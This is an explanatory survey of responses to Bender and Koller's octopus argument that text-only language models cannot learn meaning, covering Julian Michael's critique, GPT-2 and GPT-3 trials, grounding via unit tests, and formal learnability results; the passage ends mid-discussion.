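# Responses to Emily M. Bender's octopus argument about language models and meaning

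## Bender and Koller's argument, step by step

The linguists Emily M. Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, put forward the octopus argument in a 2020 conference paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text by predicting words that are missing or that come next. Researchers and journalists often wrote that these programs, of which Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were leading examples at the time, understood what they read. Bender and Koller disagreed, arguing that a program with only text to learn from cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets and however clever it is. They illustrated this with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable.

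The dispute began two years before the paper. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces it to a blog post and a reply, which set off a Twitter discussion that some call the 2018 Semantics Megathread. A week later, the researcher Sebastian Ruder covered the exchange in a newsletter, *Learning Meaning in NLP, Recurrence in NNs, Q&A with Yoshua Bengio*. Ruder described the question as whether a model trained only on raw text could learn the meaning of a sentence. Ruder thought that predicting words gives some signal about meaning, but that a fuller grasp would need extra assumptions built into the model. Bender thought the answer was no, and said so repeatedly. In 2025 Bender told Quanta Magazine that the arguments had become unending (one was about using BERT to fill in the blacked-out parts of the Mueller report) and that Koller had proposed a peer-reviewed paper to end them.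 The paper won the award for best theme paper at ACL 2020, the main conference in computational linguistics, but the arguments continued.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve or convey with an utterance, such as passing on a fact or getting somebody to open a window. Intents are about something outside language. This is usually the physical world, but it can also be an abstract one, like the state of a bank account, or one that exists only in the speaker's imagination.

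Meaning is then a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I is the set of all possible pairs of an expression and an intent. M contains only the pairs in which a speaker can use the expression to evoke the intent. One expression can appear in many pairs. For example, a speaker can say "It's cold in here" to report the temperature or to get someone to shut the window. On this account, understanding an utterance means working back from the expression, in its context, to the intent behind it.

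That leaves out something most people would also call meaning, namely whatever "It's cold in here" contributes on every occasion of its use. Linguists call this conventional or standing meaning, and Bender and Koller give it a relation of its own:

C ⊆ E × S

S is the set of standing meanings, and a language such as English supplies the pairs. Semanticists disagree about what a standing meaning is, and Bender and Koller take no side. They assume only that it must have an interpretation, for example a way to check its truth against a model of the world. The argument needs this assumption because it connects C, like M, to something outside language. Without it, a critic could say that standing meanings are just more symbols and that a program could learn C from text alone.

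Conversation relies on both relations. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then guesses at the intent from what they know about the situation and the speaker's mind. Bender (2025), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, calls the standing meaning only the first step, and gives an example from earlier work with the linguist Alex Lascarides. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A second person answers yes. The first concludes that the second thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and the second protests that they never said so. Both know what "yes" means in English, but they disagree about how much it conveyed.

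### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands. They message each other using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an undersea cable. An octopus, O, discovers the cable and taps it. O is hyper-intelligent, very good at spotting statistical patterns, and has all the time and memory it wants, but it knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands. In an interview for Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender explained that the animal was originally a dolphin, but an octopus was funnier and its surroundings are a bit less like ours. The thought experiment makes O hyper-intelligent so that a lack of intelligence can't explain any failure that follows.

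O listens for a long time and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and may treat them as more or less interchangeable. Still, if someone showed O a coconut and a mango, it could not say which was which. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller then ask whether A will notice.

A might not notice at first that O has replaced B. A and B have spent most of their evenings on small talk, which is mainly social. When A remarks on a pretty sunset, O sends the kind of reply B used to send, and A has no reason to be suspicious as long as the replies are coherent.

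Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions, and asks how B's own attempt went and what might be improved. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build the catapult or think about how it would behave. But it can look for similarly worded messages from the past. B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that reply. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller comment that A alone supplied the reply's meaning, since O meant nothing by it.

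Finally an angry bear comes after A, who grabs a couple of sticks and frantically asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Stock phrases are no use now. A needs someone who can connect the words to sticks and bears and then come up with something new, and O, Bender and Koller say, can do neither. At this point A would see through the deception, if the bear allowed time for it. (The paper's appendix adds some replies that GPT-2 gave to similar pleas, none of them helpful.)

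### Java code and unconnected photographs

To help A in the bear scene, O would need to know what the words mean, reason well, and improvise under pressure. A reader could attribute O's failure to a lack of any of these, so Bender and Koller added two narrower cases that isolate the learning of meaning.

In the first, a model of any type trains for any length of time on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The training data contains only the text of the programs, with no compiler, sample inputs or outputs. Programming languages suit the test because they have little ambiguity and depend little on context, so the meaning of a Java program can be defined as the function from its inputs to its outputs. The examiner then gives the model a program, possibly one from the training data, and asks for the result of running it.

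In the second case, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with no captions or other links between the two. It then gets a photograph and a question, such as how many of the dogs in the picture are jumping. A model without image input would fail this test simply because it could not receive the picture. This model has learned from both pictures and sentences, and lacks only the connection between them.

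Bender and Koller acknowledge that both tests are unfair. In the slides for their conference talk, they explain that the Java test is unfair because the training data leave out what the machine is supposed to do when given the code, which is the code's meaning. Bender later reused the slides in a lecture for the University of Washington course *Neural language models*.

### The five steps

Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings, whether of characters, words or sentences. Since people now use the phrase more loosely, "string predictor" is the safer term. The argument can be set out like this:

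1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. A string predictor's training data contain only form.
3. Such data give too little signal to learn the relation.
4. So a string predictor does not learn meaning.
5. So it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Step 1 is a definition, and much of the argument depends on it. Samuel Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), called the proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all of them. Someone who thinks a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words will reject step 1. Step 2 is true by the definition of a string predictor.

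Step 3 is the substantive claim. It does not follow from the first two steps, because data can carry information about things they do not contain. For example, a tracker can tell from a footprint which animal passed. Bender and Koller would say that the tracker has seen animals before, and that O lacks this kind of experience. That reply needs an argument, which they try to provide with the octopus, the Java code and the photographs.

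Bender and Koller also state this step more strongly in the paper's abstract than in the body. In the abstract they write that a string predictor has "a priori no way" of learning meaning, but in the body they write only that the signal is insufficient. Ruder's view in 2018, that text gives some signal but not enough for a full notion of meaning, contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second.

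The octopus story illustrates both step 4 and step 5, but they are different claims. Step 4 is about what a system has learned, while step 5 is the prediction that, in a long enough conversation, the string predictor's replies will reveal that it has not learned meaning. Step 5 follows from step 4 only with a further premise, that a system must know the meaning relation to keep producing the right replies indefinitely. Bender and Koller defend this premise by pointing out that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This rules out a lookup table, but it is less clear whether it rules out every other way of getting the replies right.

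Bender and Koller seem to differ in how much they care about step 5. In the conference's online discussion, which Michael quotes, Koller wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had only form to learn from. Bender wrote there that the story was meant to show what O's input lacks, and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. If a string predictor passed every test, Koller's statement would be false, but Bender could keep step 4 and give up the premise that links it to step 5.

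### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The octopus argument differs from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, although readers have often taken it for a new version of it. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese. He assumes perfect behaviour from the start, whereas Bender and Koller deny in step 5 that a string predictor could ever achieve it. A sufficiently impressive transcript would therefore count against step 5, though no transcript could count against Searle's argument.

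Searle also starts with a rulebook that someone has already written, and he does not ask how they wrote it. A rulebook compiled by fluent Chinese speakers would draw on their knowledge of meaning, whereas O has to work out its own rules from the messages on the cable. In the Gradient Dissent interview, Bender said that the octopus is about learning to understand, which neither Searle's room nor Alan Turing's original imitation game deals with.

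Bender and Koller draw on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a system's symbols can be about anything if the system connects them only to other symbols. Harnad imagined learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more characters and their definitions. Someone with a first language and experience of the world might decipher the dictionary, as scholars decipher ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language could not begin. Bender and Koller liken the string predictor to the second learner, with as much text as anyone could want in place of the dictionary. They argue that more text doesn't help, because it only gives the system more symbols to connect to each other.

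### What children need

Bender and Koller cite research against the claim that children pick up language just by hearing it, which people who think text is enough sometimes use as evidence. Patricia Kuhl found that infants growing up with English learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after playing with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching or hearing recordings of Mandarin. Other studies in the University of Washington slides link faster word learning to joint attention, where child and caregiver attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. This research refutes the claim about children but gives weaker support to step 3. Speech sounds are form, and string predictors learn form very well from text even though Kuhl's infants failed to learn it from recordings, so what babies need may be a poor guide to what machines need.

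### How far the claim reaches

Bender and Koller's claim applies to all string predictors, whatever their design, size or amount of training text. It does not extend to machines in general. Bowman complained that later papers cited the argument as though it had exposed a particular fault in current models that better training methods might fix. If the argument is sound, no improvement to the model would enable it to understand language, because the problem is in the data.

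The claim applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from form combined with some kind of grounding, a connection between words and things outside language, to the extent that the added data represent what speakers intend. The argument therefore doesn't cover models trained on captioned photographs, or voice assistants. Bender told Gradient Dissent that when Siri or Alexa sets a timer on request, it has understood to a certain extent, because its training mapped language to something external. She also said that sensors and the ability to ask people questions could take a system much further. Bender and Koller also accept that some text provides grounding, such as unit tests in code or translations paired with their originals.

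Bender and Koller accept that string predictors can learn something of value. They write that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that a sentence's grammar also reflects something about its meaning. They call this a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and they deny that a network's internal representations are meaning just because they are useful.

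## What a conversation test can show: Julian Michael's critique

Most readers of the paper focused on the octopus thought experiment, so much of the early criticism was about step 5, the prediction that a sensitive enough test will expose a string predictor. Julian Michael developed this criticism at length in *To Dissect an Octopus*, published in July 2020, within weeks of the conference. Michael was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, where Bender teaches. Bender read a draft and corrected some misunderstandings, and Koller criticized an early version of the part about Java.

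Michael organized the essay as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The first part sets out Bender and Koller's case, the second attacks it from the standpoint of a researcher who judges machines by what they do, and the third looks for what is worth keeping. The tone is friendly throughout, but in 2025 Michael described the essay more bluntly to Quanta Magazine, as a "takedown" written in good faith: "if you read between the lines, I am eviscerating." That description fits the middle part, where Michael concludes that step 5 is a narrow claim with few practical implications, much better than it fits the ending.

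### Some test or other

Bender and Koller cite Alan Turing as holding that a machine thinks if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Michael points out that Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and offered the imitation game as a replacement. Many AI researchers have followed Turing. For them, asking whether O understands English means asking what O can do with it, and all O has to do in the story is send text. On this view, it is unclear why a good enough learner couldn't work out how B's replies depend on A's messages, whatever was going on in B's head.

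Read this way, step 5 makes the following claim:

∀S ∃t: S fails t

The argument is that for every string predictor S, there is some test t, taken entirely by reading and writing text, that S fails. Without the restriction to text, the claim would be trivial, because a program with no image input fails any test with pictures in it. Monojit Choudhury summarized the argument in similar terms during the conference's online discussion, and Koller agreed.

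Michael calls this a weak claim. It is also very hard to argue with. A string predictor that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. If GPT-2 fails a test, that confirms the claim for GPT-2, but the claim covers every possible string predictor. GPT-2's failure may also be due to its size or the wording of the question.

People also fail conversation tests. Participants in the online discussion asked what would follow if B had never heard of bears, or if O sent a vague reply that B might well have sent. Michael thinks these questions miss what Bender wanted from the story, but they matter for step 5 because a failure counts against O only if B would have avoided it by knowing what the words mean.

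Reversing the order of the two quantifiers gives a much stronger claim:

∃t ∀S: S fails t

This is the claim that every string predictor fails the same test. Once somebody names the test, a single string predictor that passes it refutes the claim. Bender and Koller made one claim of this kind, about arithmetic.

### Asking a text predictor for the truth

O learned to predict what B would send, and its task stays the same after it cuts the cable, except that it now sends its predictions. Testing GPT-2 with questions is different, because OpenAI trained it to continue text from the web. When somebody types in a question, GPT-2 produces something that might plausibly follow on a web page that began that way, which could be a wrong answer, a joke or the next line of a novel. Michael calls such tests "out-of-task", because the tester wants truth or good advice from a program that learned only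 to continue text.

Michael takes an example from the researcher Allyson Ettinger, who gave BERT sentences with a word missing. For "A robin is a ___", BERT's top guesses were bird, robin, person, hunter and pigeon. For "A robin is not a ___", they were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly. Ettinger concluded that BERT couldn't prefer true completions to false ones in negative sentences of this kind. Michael suggests that it may have been able to, but that predicting text didn't require it. Writers often leave out what is obvious, so "pigs fly" may be more common in print than "pigs walk". A program that predicts text well will reproduce this pattern, known as reporting bias, regardless of what else it has learned about pigs.

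This defence works better in general than it does for the robin example. Hardly anybody writes that a robin is not a robin, so reporting bias doesn't explain BERT's first guess. The word "not" seems to have made little difference. Still, a false completion can come from ignorance or from faithful imitation of what people write, and we can't tell which from the completion alone. Michael adds that even a model that had reconstructed a human being atom for atom would fail a test of whether its predicted text was true.

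A fairer test would be closer to what the program learned to do. OpenAI had GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, write news articles and asked people to tell them from real ones. People were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Michael considers this test fair but very weak, since it involves no conversation and little that is new. Bender commented to Michael that people can do far more than write journalistic prose.

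Researchers can also explain the task better, for instance by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding "TL;DR" to request a summary. But Bender and Koller suggest that saying such a cue stands for a relation between texts may provide a signal beyond pure form. This makes step 5 even harder to test, because failure shows little if researchers don't explain the task, and Bender and Koller may not count success if they do.

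### Bears and sums

In December 2019 Bender and Koller entered A's plea about the bear into an online demo of GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt, in which a man named Robinson shouts the plea to a survivalist, and printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. In one, Robinson is told to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he is told to strap the sticks to his chest. A third includes the hashtag #YouCanDoIt and then turns into a news report about a captured bear.

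Bender and Koller thought that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but did not know what those words meant. They also noticed that GPT-2's output depended heavily on the characters in the prompt. When Crocodile Dundee replaced the survivalist, his advice was to hug the bear and die. This fits Michael's diagnosis, because GPT-2 was continuing a story about a film character and had not been asked for sound advice.

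Bender and Koller also tried "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. One continuation became a conversation between characters from the film *Frozen*, and a wrong sum in fictional dialogue is hardly a mistake. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any string predictor.

That was already wrong when they presented the paper. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 but still a string predictor. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on it. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

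The bear scene is meant to show that B can handle a new situation, think ahead and invent something. Michael saw little of this in the program's advice, which roughly repeated what the National Park Service says about bears. Unlike O, the program had been trained on much of the web, so a bear attack was not new to it. Michael also objected that Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully to get the kind of answer he wanted, which a person running from a bear could not do. This objection fits poorly with Michael's defence of GPT-2, that nobody had asked it properly, because a careful prompt may be a proper way of asking. Careful prompting becomes a problem when the prompt contains part of the answer, or when someone tries many prompts and keeps the best reply.

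The arithmetic is better evidence, because an answer is either right or wrong. "Three plus five equals eight" must have appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3 could have recalled it. But GPT-3 could also do some three-digit arithmetic, and *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to an article by Floridi and Chiriatti, argues that recall cannot explain this. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems and found only two. GPT-3 had apparently learned a method that sometimes worked on problems outside its training data.

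Bender and Koller chose arithmetic because they thought it required a system to interpret language into an external world, the world of numbers. If it does, GPT-3 learned something about the relation between words and that world from text alone, which is a problem for step 4. If it doesn't, GPT-2's wrong sums weren't evidence that it lacked meaning. The second option seems easier to defend, since schoolchildren add large numbers by following rules for written digits, and no comparable rules for written words would let O learn what a coconut is. So the result refutes the claim about arithmetic but doesn't show that a string predictor could learn about coconuts.

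Other trials of GPT-3 were less clear. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 tests from August 2020, which Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them because OpenAI had refused them access. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed tests, and called the totals essentially meaningless. Different questions could have produced quite different totals. The linguist Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine about trying to show colleagues that GPT-3 was a party trick by giving it logic questions Potts expected it to fail. After several attempts, Potts had to admit to them that it was "much more than a party trick."

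### Why newer models don't settle it

Language models have improved greatly since 2020. In March 2025, Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI debated whether such models understand. According to the hosts' summary, the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bubeck said that models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone within a couple of years. This progress may seem to show that step 5 is false.

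But most of these models are no longer string predictors in Bender and Koller's sense. Pre-training builds a general model, mostly by having it predict text. Post-training then turns it into a model that follows instructions, as ChatGPT does. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers also have models attempt mathematics and programming problems, check the results automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. Many models also learn from images.

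All of this adds the kind of data that Bender and Koller said was missing. Their paper mentions dialogues annotated for success as a possible source of grounding, because the annotations indicate whether people used the words well. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers carry similar information. A program that learns from running its own code gets the outputs that the Java test withholds. Under Bender and Koller's argument, such systems could learn some meaning, so their success does not contradict it.

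Bowman complained in 2021 that people cited the argument as though it were about the faults of current models. Today it is a mistake to cite it as proof that chatbots understand nothing, or to cite chatbots as proof that it was wrong. Bender herself seems to make the first mistake. According to the museum's account of the debate, she said that large language models are trained only to look at the form of words. This was true of GPT-3 in 2020, but the chatbots of 2025 were also trained on ratings and checked results.

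A direct test would need a powerful model trained only on text, with no post-training. Even that test would be less clean now than in 2020, because the web now contains a lot of text written by post-trained chatbots.

### Bender's replies

Bender's first reply, from the 2020 discussion, is that the octopus only illustrates what is missing from a string predictor's input. Michael accepts this as a reading of the paper, and on that reading, a clever way for O to pass the test in the bear scene would not undermine Bender and Koller's main reason. But this reply defends only step 4, not step 5. If Bender gives up the premise linking the two steps, the argument no longer supports any prediction about what string predictors can do.

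Her second reply is that listeners supply the sense themselves. In Bender and Koller's account, A assumes that O means something by its messages because people who send English sentences usually do. She interprets the messages as she would B's, and attributes to O an intent it never had. They point to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that people became attached to even when they knew it was a program. Bender made the same point in the 2025 debate, saying that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of it.

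This explains well why "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies A, and it is a reason to distrust anyone who concludes from a pleasant chat that a program understands them. But it doesn't explain correct answers. A generous reader can't make a wrong sum right or faulty code run. If A followed O's suggestions for the catapult and it threw coconuts twice as far, her interpretation of O's words would not account for the extra distance. Bender could fairly reply that a pocket calculator also gets sums right and nobody thinks it understands them. But a calculator handles only sums, and step 5 is about a conversation that can turn to any subject.

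The Computer History Museum reports that Bender also said in the debate that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. She said the data needed to check it must be open, because otherwise text that looks like reasoning may show only how closely a system models its training data. She added that any benchmark covers only a selection of what is in the world. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, but thought people could judge it by interacting with a system and probing how deep it goes. He also called understanding a continuum and said it was "in the eye of the beholder."

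Bender is more convincing than Michael about evidence. People who test a model by talking to it may credit it with meaning they supplied themselves, and they can't tell recall from generalization without knowing its training data. OpenAI could search for those 2,000 subtraction problems because it had that data. Bender's demand for extraordinary evidence is less convincing, at least as a defence of step 5, because step 5 is itself a sweeping claim about every string predictor anyone could build. It would also help to know in advance what evidence would be enough.

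Michael gives an example involving the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a test in which a program has to work out, for instance, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." At a symposium in 2015, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, what to make of a statistical learning system that passed. She answered that "the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She was right. Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers found patterns in the questions that made them easier than intended. But Michael warns that no evidence could change the mind of someone who always answers this way.

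So Koller's version of step 5 is not really testable, because no conversation is long enough to refute it. A testable version would need a task specified beforehand, answers known to be absent from the training text, a model trained only on text, and a way to judge the result other than a reader's impression. Bender and Koller came closest to this with arithmetic, where the prediction failed.

### What Michael accepts

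Michael considers the octopus a poor test, but says the paper is still valuable if one asks how O produces its replies. A system could do well by looking up similar cases in a vast memory, which few people would call understanding. Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, had built a language model that predicted text better by explicitly retrieving text from its training data. Michael takes Bender and Koller to mean that O would need understanding to generalize correctly. He suggests that a better test would control a system's training data and then check how it handles cases missing from that data.

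Michael also worries about causation. O can only watch while it learns. It may notice that some messages tend to follow others without learning why people send them, so its predictions may go wrong when circumstances change, for example when bears become common. Learners usually separate cause from coincidence by intervening and seeing what happens. Once O has cut the cable, it can test how A responds to different messages, but it still can't handle physical objects such as coconuts. Michael admits to not knowing enough about causality to take this further.

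Michael also questioned the word "understanding". A model that answers factual questions correctly might have stored facts, or it might equally have stored what encyclopedias tend to report or what American schools teach, which mostly agrees with the facts but sometimes doesn't. He saw no reason to believe that language models distinguished between these, and thought that saying they "understand" implicitly assumes that they do. Michael ended the essay by agreeing with the computational linguist Philip Resnik, who advised anyone hearing that a system understands language to "put your hand on your wallet and keep it there."

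## How much meaning can be recovered from text

Step 2 is that a string predictor's training data contain only form, and step 3 is that such data give too little signal to learn meaning. The obvious reply is that people often learn about things missing from their data. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives the example of a hidden Markov model, a statistical model which assumes that something unseen moves between a few states, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. If you write down every day whether your neighbour goes out with an umbrella or sunglasses, a hidden Markov model can use these notes alone to sort the days into two kinds and work out how often each kind follows the other. The model can't tell you that one kind is rainy, but you could supply that label by looking out of the window once.

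Michael suggests counting bits to measure how much the model learned at each stage. Describing everything it worked out from the notes takes many bits, while identifying which kind of day is rainy takes only one. Michael admits that the example makes learning easier, because the learner is given the type of model that produced the data. Graham Neubig made a similar point about language in the conference's online discussion. He said that training on text might produce something with the same structure as meaning, and that a learner would then need only a little grounding to connect the two.

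### Learning "lavender"

Michael applies this to colour. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word belongs on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, though it has no idea what any of these qualities are. It then follows the cable to the shore and asks A to show it something light, something dark, something warm and so on. After these few demonstrations, O can use "green" and "lavender" correctly, even though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says the only answer he can accept is that O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land."

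If the octopus, O, is hyper-intelligent, the order in which it learns things shouldn't matter. People often work out what a new word in a novel means because they already know the words around it. O saw the new word before it encountered the things the surrounding words refer to, but it has the same information in the end.

Bender accepted much of this in the online discussion. She wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, so a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could combine it with the structure "to get a long ways." She added that this was only in principle, and that she wasn't saying it was easy or that such systems existed. Michael notes that "a long ways" may not mean recovering a lot of meaning.

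Even so, the concession changes the question to one asked by Jesse Dunietz, another participant, about how much grounding a clever learner could derive from a very small initial amount and a great deal of text. Bender and Koller are still right that O can't pick out lavender before it reaches the shore. But if a few demonstrations are then enough to teach it every colour word, it had already learned most of what it needed from text, and "a priori no way" misleadingly describes what text provides.

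Two experiments bear directly on the example. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models represent colour words with a standard map of how similar different colours look to people. They found a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then gave language models a few examples that connected words to a simple world, such as "left" and a position in a grid, and tested them on related words, such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could handle several words missing from the examples. Because the grid was itself made of text, the experiment tested whether structure carries over to a new setting, not whether GPT-3 could recognize things by sight.

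### Unit tests

In Bender and Koller's Java test, the model is trained on programs but not on the results of running them. The code on GitHub still contains evidence of those results because it includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check other code. The line `assertEquals(f(x), y)` passes only if running f on x gives y. Programmers mostly publish tests that pass, so the text contains a huge number of inputs with their correct outputs.

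Bender and Koller replied to this objection that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. *To Dissect an Octopus* disputes that developers would need to do this. When a string predictor reaches `assertEquals(f(x),` it has to predict what comes next, and the best way to do that is to work out f(x), even if nobody has told it that unit tests are special. Michael finds other clues. For example, programmers almost always look up items in a list using numbers within the list's length, which reveals something about how the arithmetic that produced those numbers works.

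Calling unit tests grounding is a problem because they are text, and so count as form under Bender and Koller's own definition. If unit tests are form, then form can contain the input-output pairs that the Java test was supposed to withhold, and the example no longer supports step 3. If they are grounding, then step 2 doesn't describe a model trained on GitHub, or on any web page that gives sums with their answers. The argument would then apply only to text with all such material removed.

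Michael also concedes that programmers have habits about which outputs they test, and that a learner may be unable to separate these habits from the rules of Java.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested what a string predictor can learn from inputs and outputs. They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around an eight-by-eight grid and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the training text gave five pairs of grids, each pair showing a grid before and after the program ran. The experiment therefore differed from Bender and Koller's Java test, because the training text included inputs and outputs. It left out the intermediate states, such as where the robot was after the third instruction.

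Jin and Rinard then gave the model new pairs of grids and let it write the programs. For the first half of training only about 10% of its programs worked, but by the end 92.4% did. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity as it wrote, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe's accuracy averaged 82.3% across the three. The probes became more accurate later in the model's training, as its programs improved.

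Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had stored only the list of instructions, with the probe learning to carry them out. They assigned the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to track the robot under the altered rules. If the model held only a list, the new probes should have done about as well as the originals. They did worse, which suggests that the model's internal states followed what the instructions actually do. This is good evidence for Michael's point about hidden variables, although Karel's world is tiny and the programs had no loops or conditions. It does not show whether a model could learn the same thing from programs alone.

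### What a perfect learner could work out

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions contain enough information even for a perfect learner. They gave the learner an "assertion oracle", which correctly answers any question about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in context κ, and 0 otherwise

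This is far more than real code provides, since programmers assert only what they choose to. The learner must turn each expression into a representation. It succeeds if another program, which can't consult the oracle, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear. Sums written with only the digits 0 to 9 and the plus sign are an example. The learner lists every possible string, shortest first, and numbers them from zero, beginning with the empty string. To represent 2+2, it queries the oracle on whether 2+2 equals each string in turn. The first match is "4", which is number 5 on the list. The learner also gets 5 for 1+3, but 6 for 2+3, so it can tell which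 sums are equal without having been taught to add. However, these numbers are only labels, and nothing connects the label 5 to four coconuts.

The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues imagine a set of Python programs, each containing a function `leq()` that checks whether n < M, where n is a number written in the program and M is a constant, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. The learner can ask whether `leq()` has the same value as `True` for particular values of n. Suppose it tries values up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the answer for n = 1,001 would be no. However many questions the learner asks, there is always a larger n it hasn't tried, so it can't be sure of handling every program correctly.

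Merrill and colleagues concluded that this strengthens Bender and Koller's claim about unit tests. They made no strong claim about English, though they expected it to be harder than code. The proof shows that assertions may not be enough, but it assumes that the learner must make no mistakes and that n has no upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find where the answers change.

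Using the theorem against string predictors also has a more basic problem. Someone who ran these programs one by one on a computer would get the same answers as the learner, and after any number of runs they couldn't rule out a larger M either. This person has the inputs and outputs that the Java test withholds, yet they are no better off. So the learner fails because it has only finitely many examples, and grounding of this kind wouldn't help.

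People deal with this problem by preferring simpler explanations. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a set of undergraduate teaching materials, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that O could do the same. Astronomers tried to explain the movements of the planets long before they knew what caused them. O could likewise consider all possible theories of the world above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked such built-in preferences, and so wrongly predicted that string predictors couldn't do arithmetic.

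The comparison slightly overstates O's position, because astronomers could see the planets. Simplicity also can't decide between equally simple theories. A theory that swapped left and right throughout might fit the messages as well as the correct one. O would need something else to choose between them, though it needn't be much. Guerzhoy asks students whether constants such as π could help. O could calculate π and then recognize its digits in the messages without going ashore.

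### Intent without context

A paper from August 2026 sets a different kind of limit. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, asked how often a listener could recover what a speaker intended from a single utterance with no context. They start from an identity:

H(intent | utterance) = H(intent | utterance, context) + I(intent; context | utterance)

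The left side is how uncertain the listener remains about the intent after hearing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is small. The last term is what the context would have added. If there are k possible intents, the probability p of guessing correctly can't exceed this limit:

p ≤ 1 − (H(intent | utterance) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1)

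H₂(p), the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, is never more than one bit. The more uncertain the meaning remains once the words are known, the lower the maximum accuracy of the guess.

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" may be about you, me or somebody else. Cheng and Cotterell tried to predict the pronoun in about 905,000 lines of television subtitles from language models' internal representations of each line. A fifth of the lines had dropped pronouns. They calculated that accuracy could reach at most about 93%. Reading the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time, and none of the six models did much better. They also used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips to a partner. The colour that "darkish red" refers to depends on the other two chips, and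 a system given only the words could place the colour within a set distance at most 70% of the time.

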